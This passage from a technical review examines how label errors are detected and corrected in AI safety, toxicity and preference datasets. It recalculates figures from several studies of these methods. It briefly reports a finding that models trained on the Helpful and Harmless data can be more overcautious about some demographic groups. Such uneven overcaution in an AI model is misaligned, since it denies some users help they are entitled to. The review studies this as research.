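Step 2 treats a text and its two neighbours as if three annotators had labelled the same item. If p is the share of texts that are truly unsafe, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

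P(one label is "unsafe") = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

P(two are both "unsafe") = p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)f²

P(all three are "unsafe") = p(1 − m)³ + (1 − p)f³

In the earlier example with 9,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe items, p is 0.1, m is 0.3 and f is 0.01, so these probabilities are 7.9%, 4.9% and 3.4%. Counting the patterns in a real dataset gives three equations for the three unknowns. The calculation requires neighbours to have the same true label and independent errors.

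#### Results by dataset

The table shows the share of labels that the method flagged and its estimates of the two error rates:

| Dataset | Labels flagged | Harmless texts labelled harmful (estimate) | Harmful texts labelled harmless (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.82% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Severe toxicity | 5.40% | 26.5% | 35.7% |
| Obscene | 2.22% | 36.9% | 27.4% |
| Sexually explicit | 2.35% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
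| Identity attack | 5.74% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Insult | 4.39% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Threat | 3.95% | 32.9% | 18.4% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% |

The algorithm flagged an average of 6.16%, which Zhu and colleagues report as the average rate of label errors. Without the two Anthropic datasets, the average is 4.5%. Both figures count suspected errors, and people checked only a sample of them.

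The estimated error rates for Civil Comments can't describe the whole dataset. If annotators had marked 29.7% of the non-toxic comments as toxic, and a larger share of the toxic ones, at least 29.7% of all labels would be "toxic", but only 14% are. The estimates may come from a rebalanced sample, or neighbouring comments may often have different true labels, which the method would count as noise.

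The high figures for the Anthropic data partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues built the two datasets. They split each red-team conversation into single exchanges and gave each exchange the whole conversation's label. In one exchange they list as an error, the user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. It was probably labelled "harmful" because of something said elsewhere in the conversation.

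Zhu and colleagues split each pair of conversations in the Harmless dataset and labelled the preferred one "harmless" and the other "harmful". The two conversations usually differ only in the last reply, so they are probably close neighbours, but they always have opposite labels. The estimated transition matrix has two identical rows, which means the labels carry no information about harm. They attribute most of this noise to the split.

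A loss-based detector would do no better, because a model that can't predict these labels gives every example about the same loss.

#### The human check

Zhu and colleagues had in-house annotators check 2,000 comments from the toxicity dataset:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comments checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels judged wrong | 415 | 189 |

They report that the algorithm found 415 of the 604 errors, or 68.7%. That figure is recall on a sample in which half the comments were flagged, but only 4.82% were flagged in the whole dataset. When the results are scaled to the whole dataset, flagged errors make up 2.0% of all comments and unflagged errors 18.0%, so the algorithm found only about a tenth of the errors.

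This calculation also implies that 20% of all the labels are wrong, which may be too high. Zhu and colleagues had labelled a comment "toxic" if at least 30% of its original raters called it toxic. If the in-house annotators used a different standard, some of the 604 errors are differences between the two standards.

The flags were much more reliable in one direction than in the other:

| Suggested change | Flags | Confirmed |
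|---|---|---|
| "Non-toxic" to "toxic" | 903 | 342 (38%) |
| "Toxic" to "non-toxic" | 97 | 73 (75%) |

Accepting all 1,000 suggestions would correct 415 labels and introduce 585 errors. The flags are more useful for choosing which comments to recheck. A flagged comment had a 41.5% chance of being mislabelled, compared with about 20% for a random one, so checking flagged comments roughly halves the reading needed to find each error. Zhu and colleagues claim a reduction of about 90% for finding toxic comments labelled "non-toxic", but they assume that such comments make up only 3% of the total.

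Some of the suggestions for the chatbot data are also doubtful. The algorithm changed the label of instructions for siphoning petrol from "unsafe" to "safe". It made the same change for an answer that links vaccine preservatives to autism before stating that there is no proof.

#### The effect of changing the labels

Zhu and colleagues then trained two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the original labels and on the labels as changed by the algorithm. The table shows some of the results for BERT, as F1 scores for Civil Comments and accuracies for the rest. In each cell, the first number is for the original training labels and the second for the changed ones:

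| Dataset | Tested on labels of the same kind | Tested where the algorithm left the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.8 → 73.5 | 72.5 → 74.3 |
| Severe toxicity | 7.9 → 46.5 | 8.3 → 26.5 |
| Obscene | 53.2 → 50.9 | 54.4 → 55.5 |
| BeaverTails | 88.4 → 92.1 | 91.6 → 92.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 86.0 → 91.4 | 90.2 → 91.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.7 → 68.8 | 48.0 → 63.2 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 79.3 → 82.1 | 82.1 → 82.9 |

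Both tests favour the changed labels, because making a text's label match those of neighbouring texts makes it easier to predict, whether or not the new label is right. The second test keeps only the texts whose original labels fitted their neighbours' labels well enough. The gain on the Harmless data, for instance, may show only that the new labels are more regular.

A test against human labels is more convincing, but it used F1, which can rise when labels get worse. On the 2,000 checked comments, BERT's F1 score rose from 47.3% to 53.9% and GPT-2's from 41.3% to 55.2%. Half of these comments were flagged ones. On those 1,000, changing the labels reduced agreement with the in-house annotators from 585 comments to 415 but raised the labels' F1 score from 10% to 54%. This happened because F1 ignores correctly labelled non-toxic comments, and the changed labels mark 90% of the flagged comments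 as toxic.

### Neighbours and losses compared

The sentence encoder isn't trained on the dataset's labels, so it can't memorise them, and the user doesn't need to choose a warm-up length. The 2026 audit by Li and colleagues handles memorisation differently, using the gradients of individual examples in a trained model. On CIFAR-10 models that had fitted their wrong labels, it recovered 54% to 96% of the true noise rate, while methods based on predictions or feature margins recovered at most 6%.

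Neighbour-based methods can mislead because a general-purpose encoder measures similarity of meaning rather than similarity of harm. Two answers to a question about picking a lock, one with instructions and one with a refusal, share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the encoder may place them close together although their true labels differ. A classifier trained on the labels can learn that refusals are safe, and its losses then reflect the difference between the two answers.

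Both signals miss errors that follow a consistent rule, and safety data contains many such errors. *Protect* (2025), a paper on enterprise guardrails, reports that many labels in public safety datasets depended on keywords rather than context. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) notes that hate speech is rare online, so researchers often collect it with keyword searches. Words such as "gay" then occur far more often in toxic training examples than in others. If annotators or keyword rules mark harmless posts as harmful when they contain such a word, the posts' neighbours have the same wrong label, and a trained model gives that label a low loss.

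The Helpful and Harmless dataset has a similar imbalance. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in its harmless portion, where workers tried to provoke harmful responses. Chehbouni and colleagues found that models trained on the dataset could be more overcautious about some demographic groups than others.

### Losses on guardrail and moderation data

A guardrail is a model that screens a chatbot's prompts or replies for harmful content. Few studies have applied loss-based detection directly to guardrail, toxicity or moderation data. One that does is by Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, from Apple. They train a classifier with 300 million parameters and clean its training data as follows:

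1. Train until the loss converges, using the cross-entropy minus an entropy term that rewards spreading the loss across the examples in a batch.
2. Plot a histogram of the losses. On WildGuard, a public set of prompts, it showed three humps, which Ilin and colleagues interpret as safe prompts, unsafe prompts and anomalies.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture and remove the examples in the component with the highest mean.

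The third hump was hard to see with ordinary cross-entropy. The entropy term may help, as DivideMix's confidence penalty does, by keeping the losses from collapsing towards zero.

These are the results on four test sets, where AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Test set | F1, original data | F1, cleaned data | AUPR, original data | AUPR, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.702 | 0.694 |
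| ToxicChat | 0.492 | 0.589 | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 | 0.988 | 1 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.931 |

F1 rose on all four benchmarks, but AUPR rose only on WildGuard and fell slightly on two of the others. Only F1 depends on the model's cutoff between safe and unsafe, so much of the gain may come from a shift in that cutoff. The HarmBench result fits this explanation. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so precision is always 1, and the F1 scores imply that recall rose from 73% to 98%, which a model can achieve by classifying more prompts as unsafe.

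Ilin and colleagues don't report a human check of the removed prompts, so the results don't show how many had wrong labels. In the earlier safe/unsafe calculation, the group with the highest loss contained only safe items labelled "unsafe". Removing such a group would leave every unsafe item wrongly labelled "safe" in the dataset.

WildGuard seems to contain many questionable labels. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, which includes this training set. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of the prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Safe-to-harmful changes were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, than among ordinary ones (18.7% against 7.0%). A disguise that misled the original labelling may also mislead a classifier, which would then give the wrong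 label a low loss.

In these percentages, "harmful" includes prompts the annotators marked as either completely or uncertainly harmful, and "safe" includes prompts they marked as either completely or uncertainly safe.

Studies of related signals have difficulty finding a reliable standard for checking labels. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) applies confident learning separately to posts about different groups in a hate-speech dataset, because error rates may differ between groups. The dataset's raters judged whether each post was hate speech and also answered detailed questions, such as whether it incites violence or humiliates someone. These answers provide a second measure for checking the simple label.

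Successful cleaning can look useless if the test labels contain errors too. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) compared three detectors on 870,514 apps labelled by whether they had been removed from the store. All three flagged 7,598 apps in common, less than 1% of the data. Deleting flagged apps or flipping the labels of those flagged by all three didn't improve the classifier, and the largest change in ROC-AUC was a loss of 0.0055. The paper suggests that the flagged apps were difficult cases that the classifier needed. It also points out that the test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so a classifier that had learned to avoid the errors would be marked wrong wherever the test labels repeated them.

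### What a flagged safety label can mean

A high loss on a safety label can indicate an error, but it can also mean that the harm is rare in the data. In the earlier calculation, a model that had learned only label frequencies gave every "unsafe" label a high loss. Within the unsafe class, a model trained on few examples of a particular harm may also give their correct labels a high loss. This could affect terrorism and animal abuse, which were much less common subjects of the red-team attacks than discrimination and hate speech.

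Comparing an example with its nearest neighbours doesn't solve this problem for rare harms. If a dataset has only five examples of some harm, at least six of the ten nearest neighbours of each must be something else. An auditor could check whether the examples flagged as mislabelled cluster in rare categories, but this requires knowing the categories. Harandizadeh and colleagues count only 742 red-team conversations with human topic tags, or 1.9% of the dataset.

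The label may also follow a different policy. Suppose a company used to treat every post containing a reclaimed slur as unsafe, then changed its rule to allow such posts, and its dataset mixes labels from before and after the change. As with annotators who apply different rules, the less common label for these posts has the higher loss. A detector therefore flags either the old labels or the new ones, whichever set is smaller, even though the annotators followed the rule they had at the time.

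Merging public datasets has the same effect. *DT-Guard* (2026) combines 1.9 million samples from public safety datasets and notes that these use different label categories and annotation criteria. It compares every original label with a new one from a language model, sends mismatches to further voting and expert review, and adds a "borderline" class. To evaluate a moderation model, *PolyGuard* (2025) had GPT-4o label prompts from two test sets twice, once under the instructions of each of two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis 1.0. The two labels for a prompt can differ without either being a mistake.

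Even a shared list of categories may not make labels consistent. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) mapped prompts for image generators to a common set of harm categories. The new labels often disagreed with the original categories, for example when a prompt about crime also concerned economic harm. The review recommends detailed definitions and labelling guidelines as well as a standard list.

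Annotators can also disagree under the same policy. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" by three crowdworkers. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the posts in which all three workers saw some harm but disagreed about whether the post was hate speech. If a model learns to predict a two-to-one split, the majority label has a loss of 0.41 and the minority label 1.10. A detector may therefore flag the minority label, although all three workers agreed that the post was harmful. Annotator-aware models can show whether a worker repeatedly uses a different threshold for hate speech, but they can't determine which threshold is correct.

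*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) tests whether language models can separate mistakes from subjective judgements. Its baseline prompts a model to assess whether a label makes sense under some reasonable interpretation of the text. By this standard, someone could accept both "hate speech" and "offensive" as labels for the same text but reject "normal".

The number of errors found in a dataset can depend on how many annotators must agree that a label is wrong. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 German newspaper comments from a hate-speech test set. Each disagreed with between 16 and 26 of the original labels (18% to 29%), but all four agreed that the label was wrong for only five comments (5.5%).

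They also marked between 18 and 45 of the comments as impossible to judge without more context. A reply such as "they should all go home" could be about football fans or refugees. If the dataset doesn't include the article and earlier comments, a high loss on that reply may reflect missing information, and rereading the reply alone won't settle its label.

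## Wrong labels in preference pairs

Developers often train chatbots on preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response an annotator preferred, for example because it was safer. In the Anthropic data, much of the noise came from splitting pairs into single "harmless" and "harmful" examples. Keeping the pairs whole avoids this, because the label then means only that one response is better than the other. A pair is mislabelled if the dataset lists the worse response as preferred, and swapping the two responses corrects the label.

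### The loss of one pair

One way to use preference pairs is to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). The loss of a pair is the cross-entropy for that prediction:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it derives the scores by comparing the chatbot with a frozen reference copy from before this stage of training. The difference between the two scores is the margin:

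m = β × [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here π is the probability the chatbot assigns to a response, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss is −ln σ(m).

Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −110 and lowers that of the rejected one from −100 to −110. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the dataset had the label the wrong way round, the same model would have a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13. The two losses always differ by exactly the size of the margin:

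| Margin under the correct label | Loss with the correct label | Loss with the label swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

When DPO begins, the chatbot and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The losses can't reveal any errors until DPO has changed the chatbot, however capable the pretrained model is. A small β also keeps the losses close together. With β = 0.01, the margin in the example would be only 0.2.

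### Near-ties

In some pairs, neither response is better. The loss for these pairs stays near 0.69 whichever response the dataset lists as preferred, as it does for any example with two equally defensible labels. A two-part mixture has no component for such pairs.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 pairs have a clearly better response and 4,000 are ties. Annotators mislabel 10% of the clear pairs, and the model has learned these frequencies without memorising individual labels:

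| Group | Pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, labelled correctly | 5,400 | 0.11 |
| Tied | 4,000 | 0.69 |
| Clear, labelled wrongly | 600 | 2.30 |

If a two-part mixture groups the ties with the high losses, it flags 4,600 pairs, of which 13% are mislabelled. If it groups them with the low losses, it flags exactly the 600 errors. Real preferences range from evenly split to nearly unanimous, so the losses may have no clear gap on either side of the ties.

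Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, calculate how accurate a model must be before its losses separate correct labels from wrong ones. Let η be the rate at which labels are swapped at random. Let P₁ be the share of people who would prefer the better response in a correctly labelled pair, and P₂ the same share for a mislabelled pair. To guarantee that the correct pair has the lower loss, the model's predicted probabilities must be within this distance of their ideal values:

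(1 − 2η)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

If 30% of labels are swapped, the limit is 18 percentage points when both shares are 95%, but only 4 points when both are 60%. The 4-point limit is hard to meet while a model is still training. Gui and colleagues derived the same half-the-gap condition for ordinary classes.

### Losses that assume one flip rate

Some methods change the loss to make training less sensitive to swapped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two losses that assume every label has the same probability ε of being swapped. If L(m) = −ln σ(m) is the ordinary DPO loss, they are:

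conservative DPO (cDPO) = (1 − ε) × L(m) + ε × L(−m)

robust DPO (rDPO) = [(1 − ε) × L(m) − ε × L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, these give:

| Loss | Margin of 2 | Margin of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| cDPO | 0.53 | 1.73 |
| rDPO | −0.54 | 2.79 |

The cDPO loss is lowest when the model gives the listed preference a probability of 0.8, so training doesn't push the model to be more certain than that. The rDPO loss cancels the effect of swapped labels on average. Suppose a pair's correct margin is 2 and its label is swapped 20% of the time. The rDPO loss is −0.54 with the correct label and 2.79 with the swapped one, so the expected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the DPO loss with the correct label.

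This correction needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Compared with having no flipped labels, keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. Their theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

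Neither loss identifies which pairs are wrong. A single flip rate also can't describe annotators who make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for instance because they favour long answers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) allows the flip rate to depend on the pair and on which response is better. Suppose 90% of careful readers would prefer a short answer to a long one. If annotators swap 40% of the labels that should favour the short answer and none of the others, only 54% of labels favour it. The ideal margin then falls from 2.20, a clear preference, to 0.16, which is close to a tie.

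To undo this shift, training would have to give each label for the short answer 7.7 times as much weight as each label for the long one. The true preferences are unknown, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to choose weights that keep the chatbot's preferences consistent between the original prompt and a version translated into Chinese and back. This check may miss a bias towards long answers, because a chatbot with that bias would probably favour them with either wording.

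Another way to vary the correction is to estimate a confidence for each pair. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, using a small reward model that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input. The estimate replaces ε in cDPO. On three safety benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of unsafe output was 10.8% with DPO and 5.9% with their method. They also generated new training pairs, so the confidence values alone may not explain the gain. Their printed formula weights the reversed label by the confidence in the chosen response, so an implementer should probably use 1 minus that confidence.

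### ROPO: filtering pairs by loss

ROPO applies small-loss selection to preference pairs. It alternates between training the chatbot and removing a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest losses. It also recovers some of the information in the discarded prompts through rejection sampling, which generates new responses and keeps the suitable ones.

Liang and colleagues change the loss as well, because DPO gives the most influence to pairs that contradict the model. In DPO, a pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m), which approaches 1 as the margin becomes very negative. ROPO uses

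weight = 4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−m) × [1 + α × σ(m)]

where α sets how strongly to limit contradictory pairs. With α = 10, the weights are:

| Margin | DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

ROPO gives a pair that strongly contradicts the model less influence than a borderline one. This slows the memorisation of wrong labels, so wrongly labelled pairs still have high losses at the filtering step. Liang and colleagues report that ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% when they swapped 40% of the labels.

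The procedure always converges, because neither step can increase the total loss of the pairs it keeps. As with other small-loss methods, that total can fall even if many of the remaining labels are wrong. The user must also decide how many pairs to remove.

### PLC-DPO: correct, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, keep every pair and change how the chatbot trains on it. Their method, posterior label correction, gives each pair three weights, for the possibilities that its label is correct, flipped or tied. With the default settings, it works as follows:

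1. Use ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training.
2. Compute each pair's margin m and convert it to z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are running estimates of the average margin and its standard deviation.
3. Give the pair three scores:
   - correct: ln a_correct + z/0.55
   - flipped: ln a_flipped − z/0.55
   - tied: ln a_tied − |z|/1.15
4. Exponentiate the scores and rescale them to add up to 1. The results are the weights w.
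5. Compute a corrected loss: w_correct × L(m) + w_flipped × L(−m) + w_tied × ln(1 + e^|m|).
6. Blend the corrected loss with the DPO loss. The corrected loss gets a share of γ × [(w_max − 1/3)/(2/3)]^0.8, where w_max is the largest of the three weights and γ rises to at most 0.85.

The constants a are starting weights. The last term in step 5 is lowest when the margin is 0, so it discourages the chatbot from preferring either response. The method holds the three weights fixed during each update, so the chatbot can't lower its loss by reclassifying the pair.

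With equal starting weights and γ at its maximum, the formulas give:

| z | Correct | Flipped | Tied | Share of corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

"Tied" never has the largest weight here, and a pair with z = 0 gets ordinary DPO training. Cho and colleagues don't list their starting weights in their table of settings, so their values may differ.

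Using z creates a more serious problem for finding errors, because it measures a pair's distance from the average margin, not from zero. Suppose the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A pair with a margin of 1 has z = −1 and a "flipped" weight of 0.91, although the model favours its label with a probability of 0.73. Even a dataset without errors has pairs below the average. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights guide training and don't prove that a label is wrong.

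#### Tests with swapped labels

To test the method, Cho and colleagues swapped labels at random in UltraFeedback, a dataset built from GPT-4's ratings of chatbot responses. They compared the trained chatbots with one trained by DPO on the unmodified labels. These are the win rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Vicuna benchmark:

| Labels swapped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
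| 5% | 66.9% | 55.6% | 46.9% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 55.0% | 48.1% |
| 20% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 40.6% |
| 30% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 38.8% |

RE-PO is a similar method that considers only correct and flipped labels. Vicuna has 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

A 7-billion-parameter model gave closer results on two other datasets, averaged over three benchmarks. Here the opponent was DPO trained on the same labels, including the swapped ones:

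| Dataset and swaps | PLC-DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar-60k, none | 50.0% | 25.9% |
| Nectar-60k, 20% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar-60k, 30% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| ORPO-mix-40k, none | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| ORPO-mix-40k, 20% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| ORPO-mix-40k, 30% | 69.5% | 68.7% |

With many swapped labels, filtering worked about as well as correction. The two differed most on the unmodified Nectar data, where PLC-DPO matched DPO and ROPO did much worse than both.

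A reward model judged most of these comparisons, and the size of the gains depends partly on the judge. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on unmodified UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna was 76.9% when judged by the reward model and 61.3% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 200 prompts from another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, also judged by Claude, PLC-DPO's win rate was 56.8% and ROPO's was 56.5%.

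The noise tests also include a method called "rDPO", whose win rate on Vicuna fell to 26.9% with 30% of labels swapped. This may not be the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, because the list of baselines cites a paper on response length for it. If it is their loss, the result would be strong evidence against assuming a single flip rate.

#### Self-confirmation

PLC-DPO corrects labels according to the chatbot's own preferences, so it could reinforce the chatbot's mistakes. Cho and colleagues tested for this by swapping 20% of the labels at random. The "flipped" weight averaged 0.473 on the swapped pairs and 0.197 on the rest, and it detected the swaps with a ROC-AUC of 0.731. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed the ROC-AUC, which rose to 0.734. The first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction, so early mistakes had little chance to spread.

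They then compared the weights with a separate reward model's preferences on 8,000 unmodified pairs. These preferences differed from 22.9% of the labels, and the "flipped" weight predicted where they differed with a ROC-AUC of 0.779. This is useful outside evidence, but both models could share a bias, such as favouring confident wording. A longer warm-up wouldn't remove a bias that the chatbot learns from the labels.

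Swapping only "hard" pairs gave much worse detection:

| Hard pairs swapped | "Flipped" weight, swapped pairs | "Flipped" weight, other pairs | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

At swap rates up to 20%, the swapped pairs looked more trustworthy than the others. One possible reason is that the original labels of many hard pairs didn't match the model's predictions, and swapping made them match. Some swaps may even have corrected errors. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the average "flipped" weight rose from 0.265 to 0.470 as they swapped more pairs, but much of that rise came from pairs they hadn't swapped.

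#### Tests with ties

Cho and colleagues also replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO then won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data, while RE-PO won 51.6%.

The method coped with ties better than it detected them. When a chatbot trained on the unmodified data classified these pairs, the "tied" weight averaged 0.094 on the inserted ties and 0.084 on the other pairs. The "flipped" weight separated the two groups slightly better (0.194 against 0.127), but the inserted ties still had an average "correct" weight of 0.711. On MultiPref, which has several human labels per pair, the "tied" weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

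The option to reverse a label mattered more for training than the option to call a pair tied. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the "flipped" state lowered the average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the "tied" state lowered it to 57.6%. These runs used the unmodified UltraFeedback labels, so the gain could come from correcting real errors or from restraining DPO.

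### SelectiveRM: choosing labels for a reward model

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare many noise-handling methods on reward models. They are a different group from the one that developed Confidence Tracking. Despite the title, their experiments use scores for single responses instead of preference pairs. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot answers with safety labels, the score is the severity of the harm from 0 to 3. They use a threshold to turn each score into a binary label, but describe the threshold as the mean in the main text and as the median in the appendix.

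Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of points:

1. Convert each prompt and response into a vector with a frozen pretrained model.
2. For every label i and prediction j, compute a matching cost: the squared distance between their two vectors plus the loss of prediction j against label i.
3. Find the cheapest matching that covers a share κ of the data.
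4. Train the reward model on the matched labels and predictions, then repeat.

If a response is labelled "severe" but the model predicts low severity for all similar responses, its label is hard to match and will probably be left out. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus an estimate of the noise rate.

They flipped 20% of the training labels and measured the mean squared error against unmodified test labels:

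| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Robust DivideMix, from *BadLabel* | 0.067 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| ILDE, the best other method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching helped only slightly, and SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets. SelectiveRM's error on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.062 without the distances between vectors, the same as ILDE's, and 0.072 without the option to leave labels out.

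These errors don't show how well each method found the wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a model that learned the noisy frequencies perfectly would predict 0.8 for every true positive and 0.2 for every true negative. Its squared error would be 0.04 even though it ranked every example correctly. A method can therefore reduce the error by making predictions more extreme. The experiments also used flip rates that were fixed or depended on the class, so they don't test the instance-dependent errors that Pan and colleagues set out to address.

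They also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning for 20 steps. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses to harmful requests, and the safety score is the share it considered safe:

| Chatbot and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ILDE | 0.740 | 0.255 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM | 0.745 | 0.268 | 0.684 |
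| LLaMA2-7B, ordinary training | 0.953 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ILDE | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.786 |
| LLaMA2-7B, SelectiveRM | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

SelectiveRM did best on every benchmark, beating ordinary training by 1 to 5 points. Even so, the Qwen chatbot gave unsafe answers to almost three quarters of the FFT requests. The comparison doesn't include Co-teaching or DivideMix.

### Estimated noise in preference datasets

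Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a software library for confident learning:

| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data) | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

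Pan and colleagues call the last column an estimated noise ratio, but it is only the number of flags divided by the number of examples. This can be far from an error rate, as with HH-RLHF, which contains pairs, while Cleanlab needs a label for each example. The appendix explains how they converted scores to labels for the three datasets used in training, but not how they converted HH-RLHF's pairs. They probably split each pair into a "good" chosen response and a "bad" rejected one, since the 321,600 examples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's public training set.

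A split like this produces flags even if every preference is correct. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, annotators always choose the better of two random responses, and a model knows each response's quality exactly. A response of quality 0.3 beats 30% of other responses, so the model gives "chosen" a probability of 0.3. Confident learning sets each class's threshold at the average probability of the observed label, which here is two thirds for both classes. It then flags every chosen response with a quality below one third and every rejected one above two thirds, which together make up 11% of the labels.

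A less capable model would flag more labels. If it couldn't predict the labels at all, its probabilities would scatter around 0.5 and it would disagree with about half of the labels. The 47.77% for SHP is close to half, so it may mainly mean that the labels are hard to predict from single responses.

A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the rest are clean either. In the chest X-ray test described earlier, confident learning found only 42.3% of the errors. If it also found 42.3% of the errors in PKU-SafeRLHF and raised no false alarms, the 1.44% flagged would imply that 3.4% of labels were wrong. Confident learning would also miss errors that follow a consistent rule. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low shares for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback as a reason to treat the datasets' original labels as reliable ground truth.

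Liang and colleagues cite studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, but they count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. The distinction matters because swapping the label corrects a mislabelled pair but doesn't help when neither response is clearly better.

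## Checking and correcting what has been flagged

A detector ranks labels by suspicion, and someone then has to decide what to do with those at the top of the list. They can delete the examples, give them less weight in training, replace the labels automatically or ask people to review them. The choice matters most when the flag is a false alarm:

| Response | If the label is wrong | If the label is correct |
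|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the error and the example | Loses a good example, often a hard or rare one |
| Down-weighting | Reduces the error's influence | Reduces a good example's influence |
| Automatic relabelling | Corrects the error if the new label is right | Creates a new error |
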